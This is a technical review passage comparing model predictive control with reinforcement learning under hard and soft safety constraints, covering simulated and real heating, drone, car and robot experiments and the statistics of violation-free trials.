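Violation rates from different plants cannot show which approach is safer, because each plant has its own limits and disturbances. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares MPC and RL on the same simulated house, with both a hard and a soft version of the same comfort limits. However, its MPC is not robust, and it reports violations only after training. Only two experiments appear to have compared robust MPC with a penalty method on the same task and counted violations during training. Robust MPC had far fewer violations in most of these tests, but it also started with more information about the plant.

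### One house and twelve penalty weights

The house is a test case from BOPTEST, a collection of detailed building simulators. It has 192 m² of floor area, a 15 kW heat pump with floor heating, and no cooling, and the simulation uses Brussels weather. The controller sets the compressor's power every 15 minutes. The comfort range is centered on 22.5 °C and extends 0.5 to 3 K to either side while the family is at home and 3 to 10 K otherwise, with the widths drawn at random for each episode. Liebeskind and colleagues measure violations in kelvin-hours (K h), so a room that is half a degree below the comfort range for two hours adds 1 K h.

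The three soft controllers are MPC, soft actor-critic (SAC), and DDPG, an RL algorithm that learns one input for each state and explores by adding noise. Each minimises energy plus w times the violation, for twelve values of w between 0.02 and 2. Hard MPC penalises slack with a weight of 1,000, which is above the threshold for an exact penalty. Hard SAC and hard DDPG are Lagrangian versions with a permitted violation of zero.

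Liebeskind and colleagues trained every learner five times with different random seeds. They tuned the learners on one set of 14-day episodes and tested all controllers on another. The table shows averages over the three test episodes outside the summer and, for the learners, the standard deviation over seeds. The baseline is a conventional controller that tracks a set temperature without forecasts.

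| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| Soft MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| Hard MPC | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 13.06 ± 5.86 |
| SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 ± 0.06 | 3.80 ± 0.29 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.81 ± 0.03 | 7.49 ± 3.31 |
| DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 ± 0.03 | 14.29 ± 6.55 |
| DDPG, w = 100 | 2.83 ± 0.10 | 5.17 ± 0.39 |
| Primal-dual DDPG (Lagrangian) | 2.76 ± 0.10 | 12.65 ± 6.02 |

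All these violations are small for a house. Even 14.29 K h over two weeks is an average of only 0.04 K.

Hard MPC used about 7% more energy than soft MPC at w = 2 and had 33% less violation. Compared with their own soft versions at the same weight, SAC-Lagrangian used 33% more energy and had 43% less violation, while primal-dual DDPG used 30% more energy and had only 11% less violation. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does, since the three soft controllers differ by at most 2% in energy at w = 2. This conclusion does not hold for violations, because soft MPC had about half the violation of either soft learner at that weight.

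MPC also had more information than the learners, because it received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances and estimated the temperatures inside the walls and floor, which the learners could not observe. MPC's advantage depended on the weather. In the two cold test episodes, some setting of MPC, or a mixture of two settings, matched or beat 9 of SAC's 16 results and 13 of DDPG's on both energy and comfort. In the mildest episode, a setting or mixture of settings of SAC likewise matched or beat 6 of MPC's 8 results on both measures.

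### Why the hard controllers still violated the limits

An episode can begin with the house outside its comfort range, and without cooling the controller cannot quickly lower a temperature that is too high. No plan then satisfies the limits, so hard MPC has to use slack. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted the controller's model to two weeks of operation, and over the next two weeks its simulated temperature had a typical error of 0.25 K. Hard MPC keeps no margin for such errors, so they can cause violations too. How much of the 4.34 K h comes from each cause is unknown.

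The Lagrangian learners cannot reach their target either. Since some episodes start outside the range, every policy has a positive expected violation, while the permitted total is zero. Each update therefore raises the multiplier. In all ten runs it reached the cap of 100 that Liebeskind and colleagues had set, and a smaller step size would only have delayed this.

The learner with hard constraints thus ends up as a learner with soft constraints and a weight of 100, and the 30% extra energy depends on where the designer sets the cap.

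SAC and DDPG with a fixed weight of 100 violated the limits less than their Lagrangian versions, perhaps partly because of how they were tuned. The search for good settings scored the fixed-weight learners on energy plus weighted violation, but scored the Lagrangian learners on energy alone, provided they violated the limits no more than the baseline did. Once a Lagrangian learner met that condition, reducing its violation further did not improve its score.

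### The energy price of an avoided kelvin-hour

At the lowest weights, the cheapest choice is not to heat at all, which leads to 2,390 K h of violation, or about 7 K on average. From there, comfort is cheap at first and then becomes expensive:

| Change in the controller | Energy per avoided K h (kWh/m²) | For the whole house (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Between neighboring weights, w from 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.0004 to 0.003 | 0.08 to 0.6 |
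| Between neighboring weights, w from 0.375 to 2 | up to 0.034 | up to 6.5 |
| From w = 2 to hard, MPC | 0.069 | 13 |
| From w = 2 to hard, SAC | 0.13 | 25 |
| From w = 2 to hard, DDPG | 0.39 | 75 |

Each further kelvin-hour of violation takes more energy to avoid because an optimal controller first avoids the violations that take the least. In the units of Liebeskind and colleagues, avoiding one more kelvin-hour is worthwhile only if it takes less than w/48 kWh/m². At w = 2 this limit is 0.042 kWh/m², or 8 kWh for the house. A higher weight raises the limit, so the controller additionally avoids only violations that took too much energy before.

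Only part of the 0.39 figure for DDPG reflects the energy needed to improve comfort. Going from w = 2 to a fixed weight of 100 raises DDPG's energy use by only about 0.08 kWh/m² per avoided kelvin-hour, close to the figure for MPC. Most of the difference arises because the Lagrangian version used almost as much energy as the version with a fixed weight of 100 but provided much less comfort.

A moderately high weight gives most of the benefit. Raising w from 0.375 to 2 cut the learners' violation by a factor of about seven and increased their energy use by 5% to 9%. The same change cut soft MPC's violation by a factor of 2.2 and increased its energy use by 3%.

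### Computing time and the missing robust controller

MPC took about 4.0 seconds to choose an input with soft constraints and 4.3 seconds with hard ones, and never more than 6.3. A learned policy took 22 microseconds, less than a hundred-thousandth of that time. Both are fast enough for a house that needs a new input every 15 minutes. Most of MPC's planning time comes from deciding whether the pump and fan run at each of 96 steps, rather than from hard limits, because such on/off choices make the optimization much harder.

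The preparation times were in the opposite order. Fitting the MPC model took 16 seconds on one processor core, while training a learner took 10 to 13 minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

Liebeskind and colleagues did not test robust MPC. Their hard MPC plans with a nominal model, exact forecasts and no constraint tightening. A robust version would need a margin for errors in the model and the weather forecast, and the experiment does not measure how much extra energy that margin would require. The experiment also covers only one house in one climate.

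They also did not count violations during training. Each learner trained for 1.2 million steps, equivalent to 34 years in the house, which was possible only in simulation. The data for the MPC model came from two weeks under the baseline controller. For a controller that has to learn in the real building, this difference could matter more than any figure in the first table.

### Robust filters against penalties during training

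Researchers can make the missing comparison in *safe-control-gym*, which simulates a pole on a cart and small quadrotors. It gives the controller the plant's equations and limits in symbolic form, so MPC and RL can run on the same task. The user can change masses and lengths or add disturbances. But the experiments that introduced the benchmark include no learner with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. Brunke and colleagues did test a penalty, and PPO with the penalty violated the limits much less during training than plain PPO. However, they tested MPC with a learned model in a separate experiment.

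Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor with 12 states along a figure eight. One group of learners received a fixed penalty for each step with a constraint violation. In the other group, a safety filter based on robust nonlinear MPC corrected each input, and the learner received a penalty for the size of the correction. They trained each variant five times. The return is the total over an episode's 250 steps, each worth up to 1 point for staying close to the path. The table reports returns from tests in which all learners flew with the filter.

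| Training method | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step | Return in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.8% | 2.3 ms | 200.2 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms | 208.3 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms | 210.3 |
| Penalty of 1 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms | 199.1 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms | 214.1 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms | 210.7 |

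The best penalty led to about 168 unsafe steps per episode, and the filter led to about one every two episodes. The filter still allowed some unsafe steps because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened its state limits.

The 300-fold difference probably overstates the advantage of robust MPC. The permitted range of positions was 5% smaller than the figure eight, so a learner that followed the path exactly had to break the limits. Training failed to converge with penalties above 1, so usable penalties could not exceed the best possible reward for a single step. Only the filtered learners always started from states that the filter had confirmed as safe. The filter's model was also very accurate in this simulation.

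Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran a second simulation with a less accurate model, to prepare for flights with a real drone. The filter's advantage was much smaller in this simulation. The learner with a penalty of 1 violated the limits in 14.3% of training steps, while the filtered learners did so in 11.9%, 6.3% or 2.7%, depending on how heavily corrections were penalized. These rates varied widely between runs. The largest measured model error was 0.127, but the filter allowed for only 0.052 because the larger errors seemed to be outliers. Its planning set therefore left out some errors that had already been observed, which breaks the central assumption of a robust guarantee. The effect of the correction weight suggests that a good part of the reduction in violations came from the penalty on corrections.

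Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) made the other direct comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. Their filter accepts an input only if the tubes of all five neural networks in its ensemble stay within the limits. They compared it with a Lagrangian learner and four other safe RL methods on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, with five runs each. The filter had far fewer violations during training but a slightly lower final reward than the Lagrangian learner.

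Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20%, reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten. They fell to zero for the pendulum and almost to zero for the drone. The cart-pole remained difficult because it starts in an unstable position, where the networks have to learn the plant's behavior before the controller can explore safely.

This filter is not strictly robust either, because it switched to soft constraints with a high penalty when it found no solution for several steps in a row. Planning failed in at most 2% of steps on most tasks, but in up to 39% on the arm. Gronauer and colleagues also counted violations differently from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. They ended an episode at the first violation, so a learner that would have stayed outside its limits for 100 steps adds only one violation to the count.

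In both experiments, robust MPC corrects an RL policy instead of controlling the plant by itself. No experiment appears to compare a penalty learner directly with a controller that narrows its set of possible plant parameters as it runs, like the one by Köhler and colleagues.

### Filters that look one step ahead

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) compares a simpler filter with both kinds of penalty on six *safe-control-gym* tasks. The filter predicts only the next state, using a linear model learned from data, so it is not MPC. When a quadrotor had to follow a path in a vertical plane, the learner had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps with the filter, 13.8 with a fixed penalty and 24.5 with a Lagrangian penalty. When a cart-pole had to follow a path, the figures were closer, at 8.0, 10.4 and 11.3 in the same order. For the quadrotor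 in three dimensions, the filter covered only a few of the limits, and its learner violated the rest about as often as a learner without protection.

The filter was less reliable than the penalty when the plant changed after training. When the quadrotor was 5% heavier than in training, the filtered learner broke a protected limit in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks, while the learner with a fixed penalty broke one in 65% of episodes on one task and 73% on the other. Replacing the learned model with the benchmark's own physical model did not help. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the failure to the motors, whose thrust could rise only 10% above what hovering requires.

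Looking only a short way ahead can also be a problem. In another benchmark, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could push away from a wall. The filtered learner left the corridor in 26% of episodes and the Lagrangian learner in 16%. A learner with a fixed penalty left in only 6%, but it made little progress along the corridor. MPC can plan the turn in advance, but none of these learners used it.

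Other recent experiments also favor filters, but none of them is a test of robust MPC against a penalty:

- In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an override and a Lagrangian learner use the same one-step safety test. The override had no violations by construction, whereas the Lagrangian learner reached 35% on a quadrotor.
- The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) prevented all violations at the end of training but not at the beginning, when its estimates of uncertainty were still inaccurate. Lagrangian learners often earned more reward, with some violations.
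- *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports violations in none of the training episodes with an MPC-based filter and in 4.6% with plain PPO, which earned 14% more reward. PPO paid no penalty for violations.
- A filter that simulates a backup maneuver before it accepts an input had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). A faster, learned version of the filter had some.

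### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparing hard and soft constraints requires a task that a safe controller can perform. Kushwaha and Biron found that *safe-control-gym* silently replaced their starting states for the quadrotor with its own defaults, so about a third of the episodes in two dimensions and two thirds in three dimensions began outside the angle limit. The standard figure eight in three dimensions also exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They had reported in an earlier version of their paper that their filter reduced violations by 96.8%, but withdrew this figure after correcting the setup. A comparison also has to count violations the same way for both kinds of constraint, including those in episodes that end early.

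Four other things must be equal:

- *Prior knowledge.* If robust MPC receives a model and a bound on its error, the penalty learner should be able to use them too, for example by training first in a simulator built from that model. In *safe-control-gym*, MPC with a badly wrong model performed as well before any learning as the RL methods did after about 1,000 seconds of data. The tenfold reduction that Gronauer and colleagues obtained from a rough model shows how much such knowledge can influence the count.
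- *Data.* The total should include everything recorded before training, along with any violations that occurred in the process. Gronauer and colleagues gave their filter 8,000 steps from a safe controller. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found their first error bound by applying random inputs in random states, which could itself break the limits on a real drone.
- *Tuning effort.* Kushwaha and Biron multiplied their penalty by 0.1 and by 10. The low penalty left the quadrotors safe but led to violations in 26% and 56% of cart-pole episodes. The high one made the cart-pole safe but cost the quadrotors 44% to 61% of their return. A single untuned weight can therefore make penalties look much worse than they are. Filters need tuning as well, and Gronauer and colleagues tried 54 settings of theirs on the pendulum, compared with nine for the Lagrangian learner. On a real machine, violations during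 these trial runs would count too.
- *Computing time.* The fastest filtered learner of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues needed 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest penalty learner to reach a return of 200, but each step took five times as long, so it needed almost three times as much computing time. A controller also has to meet its deadline at every step. With typical settings, the filter of Gronauer and colleagues took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per input on the pendulum, while a drone that needs 50 inputs per second allows 0.02.

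## Experiments on machines and in occupied buildings

On a real machine, engineers must estimate the plant's equations and the size of the disturbances. Sensor noise and imprecise actuators add errors that many proofs leave out. Trials on drones and small cars show what engineers change to make controllers with safety proofs run on hardware. In occupied houses, researchers have mostly used soft temperature limits and measured energy use and comfort.

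### Robust adaptive MPC on a quadrotor

In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Quadrotors*, Didier, Parsi and colleagues (2021) ran the tube controller of Köhler and colleagues on a Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighs 27 g. To their knowledge, nobody had applied this type of controller to a physical system before. The unknown parameter was the inverse of the mass, and the controller initially allowed for any mass from 27 to 37 g. The altitude had to stay within 0.7 m of a fixed point, and the planning problem had no slack variables.

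In simulation, the controller covered all 12 states of the drone and took 90 ms on average to compute an input, just under the 100 ms available. On the real drone, commanding each rotor's thrust directly proved difficult even with a simple feedback controller. Robust MPC therefore handled only the altitude, which has two states and one input, and ordinary feedback controllers controlled the rest of the drone's motion. Planning then took less than 5 ms.

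The original theory ignores the fact that the thrust needed to hover depends on the mass. The center of the initial parameter range corresponds to a mass of 31.2 g. If a 27 g drone applies the thrust needed to hover at 31.2 g, it accelerates upwards at about 1.5 m/s² and, without correction, leaves its permitted range in just under a second. Treating this error as a further disturbance would have kept the robust guarantee but made the controller very conservative. Didier and colleagues instead recomputed the hover thrust at every step from the center of the current parameter set, which improved tracking considerably but gave up the guarantee.

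To allow for sensor noise, Didier and colleagues ruled out a possible mass only if no permitted combination of noise and disturbance could explain the data. This makes the parameter set shrink more slowly, which is one reason the real drone took longer than the simulated one to reach its target height and stayed slightly off it.

Didier and colleagues show one flight for each of two experiments. In the first, a simple controller flew the drone for three seconds as if it weighed 37 g. Robust adaptive MPC then took over, identified the mass and brought the drone to its target height. In the second, software cut the requested thrust by 30% after 17 seconds, and the drone recovered. They do not report a violation count for either flight.

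### Safety filters on cars

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) used a soft collision limit in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*. They trained a neural network to race a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. After each episode, an expert planner computed its own input for every state the car had visited, and the network trained on the enlarged data set. The safety filter checked the network's steering and drive commands 80 times a second and planned 0.75 seconds ahead. It intervened repeatedly in the first episode, when the network steered to cut corners, but hardly at all a few episodes later. In a separate test, a human driver deliberately swerved towards the wall, and the filter kept the car on the track throughout the lap shown.

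The filter used a detailed but nominal model of the car, with no margin for model errors, and the model stayed fixed during training. Tearle and colleagues softened both the track limits and the terminal constraint so that the planning problem always had a solution. Their terminal set is valid only where the track's curvature is constant, so the car can leave it where a straight meets a bend, although they considered the set adequate in practice. The filter therefore ran without a complete safety proof. Tearle and colleagues do not report the total number of laps or violations.

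*Chronos and CRS* (2022) runs a similar filter with a nominal model on another miniature car. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a trial on a closed course with a drive-by-wire vehicle that has a motor in each wheel. A neural network learns the safe set beforehand. Computing the exact safe set is intractable for this vehicle, so the researchers check the network against a larger one trained for longer on more data. This comparison cannot reveal an error that both networks share.

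### Learning on ground robots

In earlier experiments, off-road robots learned models of their own behavior while driving. Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot (2015) combined a learned model with min-max MPC, which plans for the worst case, on a wheeled robot in difficult terrain. The robot drove conservatively at first, when the model was still uncertain. A later version with robust constraints drove a 900 kg robot at up to 2 m/s along off-road paths with tight limits. McKinnon (2021), in *Learning-Based Path-Tracking Control for Ground Robots with Discrete Changes in Dynamics*, used a probabilistic formulation that keeps the risk of collision below an acceptable threshold.

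In a master's thesis, Bonello learned a model of a small mobile robot from data and added tube-based MPC, which ran in real time on the robot. By contrast, *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes two path-following studies with learned models in which the planner used only the model's average prediction and did not tighten any limits to allow for uncertainty. Such experiments can show that learning improves tracking, but they do not test a safety guarantee.

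### A budget for violations in an occupied house

With soft temperature limits, engineers have to guess which slack price will produce an acceptable amount of violation. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones let the user choose the average violation directly. The controller measures the actual violation every 15 minutes and moves its temperature limits accordingly. With their settings, the relaxation r changes by

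r ← r + 0.25·(a − v),

where a is the permitted average violation in kelvin and v is the violation just measured. With a = 0.06 K, a step without a violation adds 0.015 K to r, while a step in which the room is 0.4 K too cold subtracts 0.085 K.

The limits in the plan start with a safety margin. A positive r first reduces this margin and can then relax the limits by up to 0.5 K beyond their nominal values. Because the adjustment depends on measured violations, the controller reacts even to violations its model did not predict. But once r is negative, the limits stay at the full margin no matter how far the user's budget has been exceeded, so the controller cannot guarantee the chosen average.

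Shi and Jones tested this in an occupied Swiss house with underfloor heating. The controller started with a model fitted to five days of data and refitted it every hour. For comparison, they ran the heat pump's own controller and MPC with ordinary soft limits.

| Controller | Days | Permitted average violation | Measured average violation | Average outdoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump's own controller | 6 | Not set | 0.008 K | 8.1 °C |
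| MPC with a budget | 6 | 0.06 K | 0.058 K | 6.3 °C |
| MPC with a budget | 6 | 0.12 K | 0.111 K | 9.7 °C |
| MPC with a budget | 6 | 0.20 K | 0.114 K | 12.6 °C |
| Soft MPC, slack weight 50 | 2 | Not set | 0.023 K | 4.8 °C |
| Soft MPC, slack weight 5 | 2 | Not set | 0.062 K | 4.8 °C |
| Soft MPC, slack weight 1 | 2 | Not set | 0.215 K | 6.6 °C |

Two of the budget runs ended just below the permitted average, even though someone opened a window during one of them. The third used little more than half its budget because the weather was mild. Even with the heating almost off for the last three days, the house did not get cold enough to use the rest. With ordinary soft limits, the average violation ranged from 0.023 to 0.215 K depending on the slack weight, and the user could not have known these figures in advance.

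Because the residents accepted lower temperatures in sunshine, Shi and Jones lowered the minimum temperature from 21.5 °C to as little as 19.5 °C when the sun was strong. They counted only temperatures below this limit as violations. Because the weather differed between runs, they do not draw conclusions about energy savings from the field trial.

### MPC and RL in the same house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct comparison of MPC and RL in an occupied house. Each controller ran for about a month in the house, which is in Indiana. Neither had temperature limits. Both were penalized for every degree of difference between the predicted temperature and the residents' target, and only the limits on heating power were hard constraints.

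The MPC controller's model stayed fixed, but the controller adjusted its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours. The RL controller was also a planner with adjustable parameters, like Zanon and Gros's. It first learned to imitate the existing heating control from a month of records. In the house, it updated its model and planning objective every night, and every two hours on the first day.

| Measure | Constant setpoint | MPC | RL |
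|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | Baseline | 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | Baseline | 11.3% (7.3% to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1% to 11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied people | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

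The savings of 18.1% and 20.9% are not significantly different, since the interval for their difference runs from about −25 to +20 percentage points. Much of the RL controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler. After Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimate for MPC was higher, but the difference was still not significant.

Residents reported discomfort three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, after the controller had let the house get cold. The controller then quickly learned to give comfort more weight. The other two reports came about three weeks into the trial, when the room was at 18 °C. The residents had stated a preference for that temperature at that time, so counting deviations from a target would have missed both complaints.

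Learning also produced a physically impossible model, in which sunshine cooled the house. One likely reason is that the controller did not deliberately vary the temperature to gain information. Another is that it planned heating power but could only send the thermostat temperature setpoints in half-degree steps, so the power used often differed from the plan. The controller still saved energy. A robust controller would have had to include the mismatch between planned and actual power in its disturbance bound.

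The RL controller took less work to set up. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take about four days of installation for either controller, plus five days of control work for MPC or two for RL. They also mention an earlier comparison in a commercial building, where communication errors often caused failures unrelated to the control algorithm.

Many field trials measure savings less carefully. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 206 tests from 104 papers and found that 71% used protocols that may give unreliable results. The rest cut costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing for at least seven days, ideally a month or longer, against a measured baseline in the same building.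 By this standard, even the six-day runs in Switzerland were slightly too short. According to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), tests that control only a few rooms often overestimate savings because heat can flow in from the rest of the building.

### How engineers choose limits and bounds

Engineers kept input limits hard in the drone, race car and house trials, as is usual. They softened the temperature limits because small violations are acceptable, and they softened the race car's track limits because the planner might otherwise have had no solution. The robust filters of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues and of Gronauer and colleagues also used slack to keep the problem solvable. Slack is therefore common even in controllers designed around a safety proof. The quadrotor's controller had no slack, but it lost its guarantee when it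 recomputed the hover thrust.

The evidence for the uncertainty bounds is also weaker than the proofs require. Didier and colleagues took their disturbance bound from simulations with wind of up to 2 m/s. They kept it for the real flights, which had no wind, to cover errors in the linear model. They do not report checking it against the real drone's errors.

Shi and Jones set their margins by comparing five days of predictions with measured temperatures. For each number of steps ahead, they chose a margin that covered 98% of the errors. Five days contain 480 steps, so about ten errors exceeded each margin even in the data used to set it. Such a margin suits a soft comfort limit, but it does not provide the bound on all errors that a robust proof requires. It can also become too small when the weather changes.

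*From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) proposes a more systematic procedure for nonlinear robots. The procedure estimates states and disturbances from recorded data, derives bounds from them, and computes the tube and terminal set for a robust controller. This took less than two hours. The controller was tested only in simulation, where the robot behaved safely despite noisy sensors and a substantially wrong model.

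### What a trial without violations can establish

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of a violation and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred runs without a violation are thus compatible with a violation in 3% of runs, and it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. For very small n the exact formula is better. It gives 45% for five runs and 95% for one, so a single successful drone flight says almost nothing about how often such flights fail.

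Control steps are a poor substitute for runs in this count because successive steps are far from independent. The race car received 4,800 inputs a minute, but successive steps shared the same tires, battery and stretch of track. While a controller is learning, the rule also limits only the average violation rate of the policies that ran, not the rate of the next policy.

Tearle and colleagues also tested their terminal set by searching for a state from which the car would leave it. None of 1,000 searches from random starting points found one. By the same rule, up to 0.3% of starting points could still lead to such a state.

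The rule of 3/n also applies to the error bound that a robust proof depends on. Suppose an engineer sets a bound in advance and then observes 480 independent errors, all within it. Up to 0.6% of future errors could still exceed the bound. At that rate, a six-day run of 576 steps would have three or four errors outside it.
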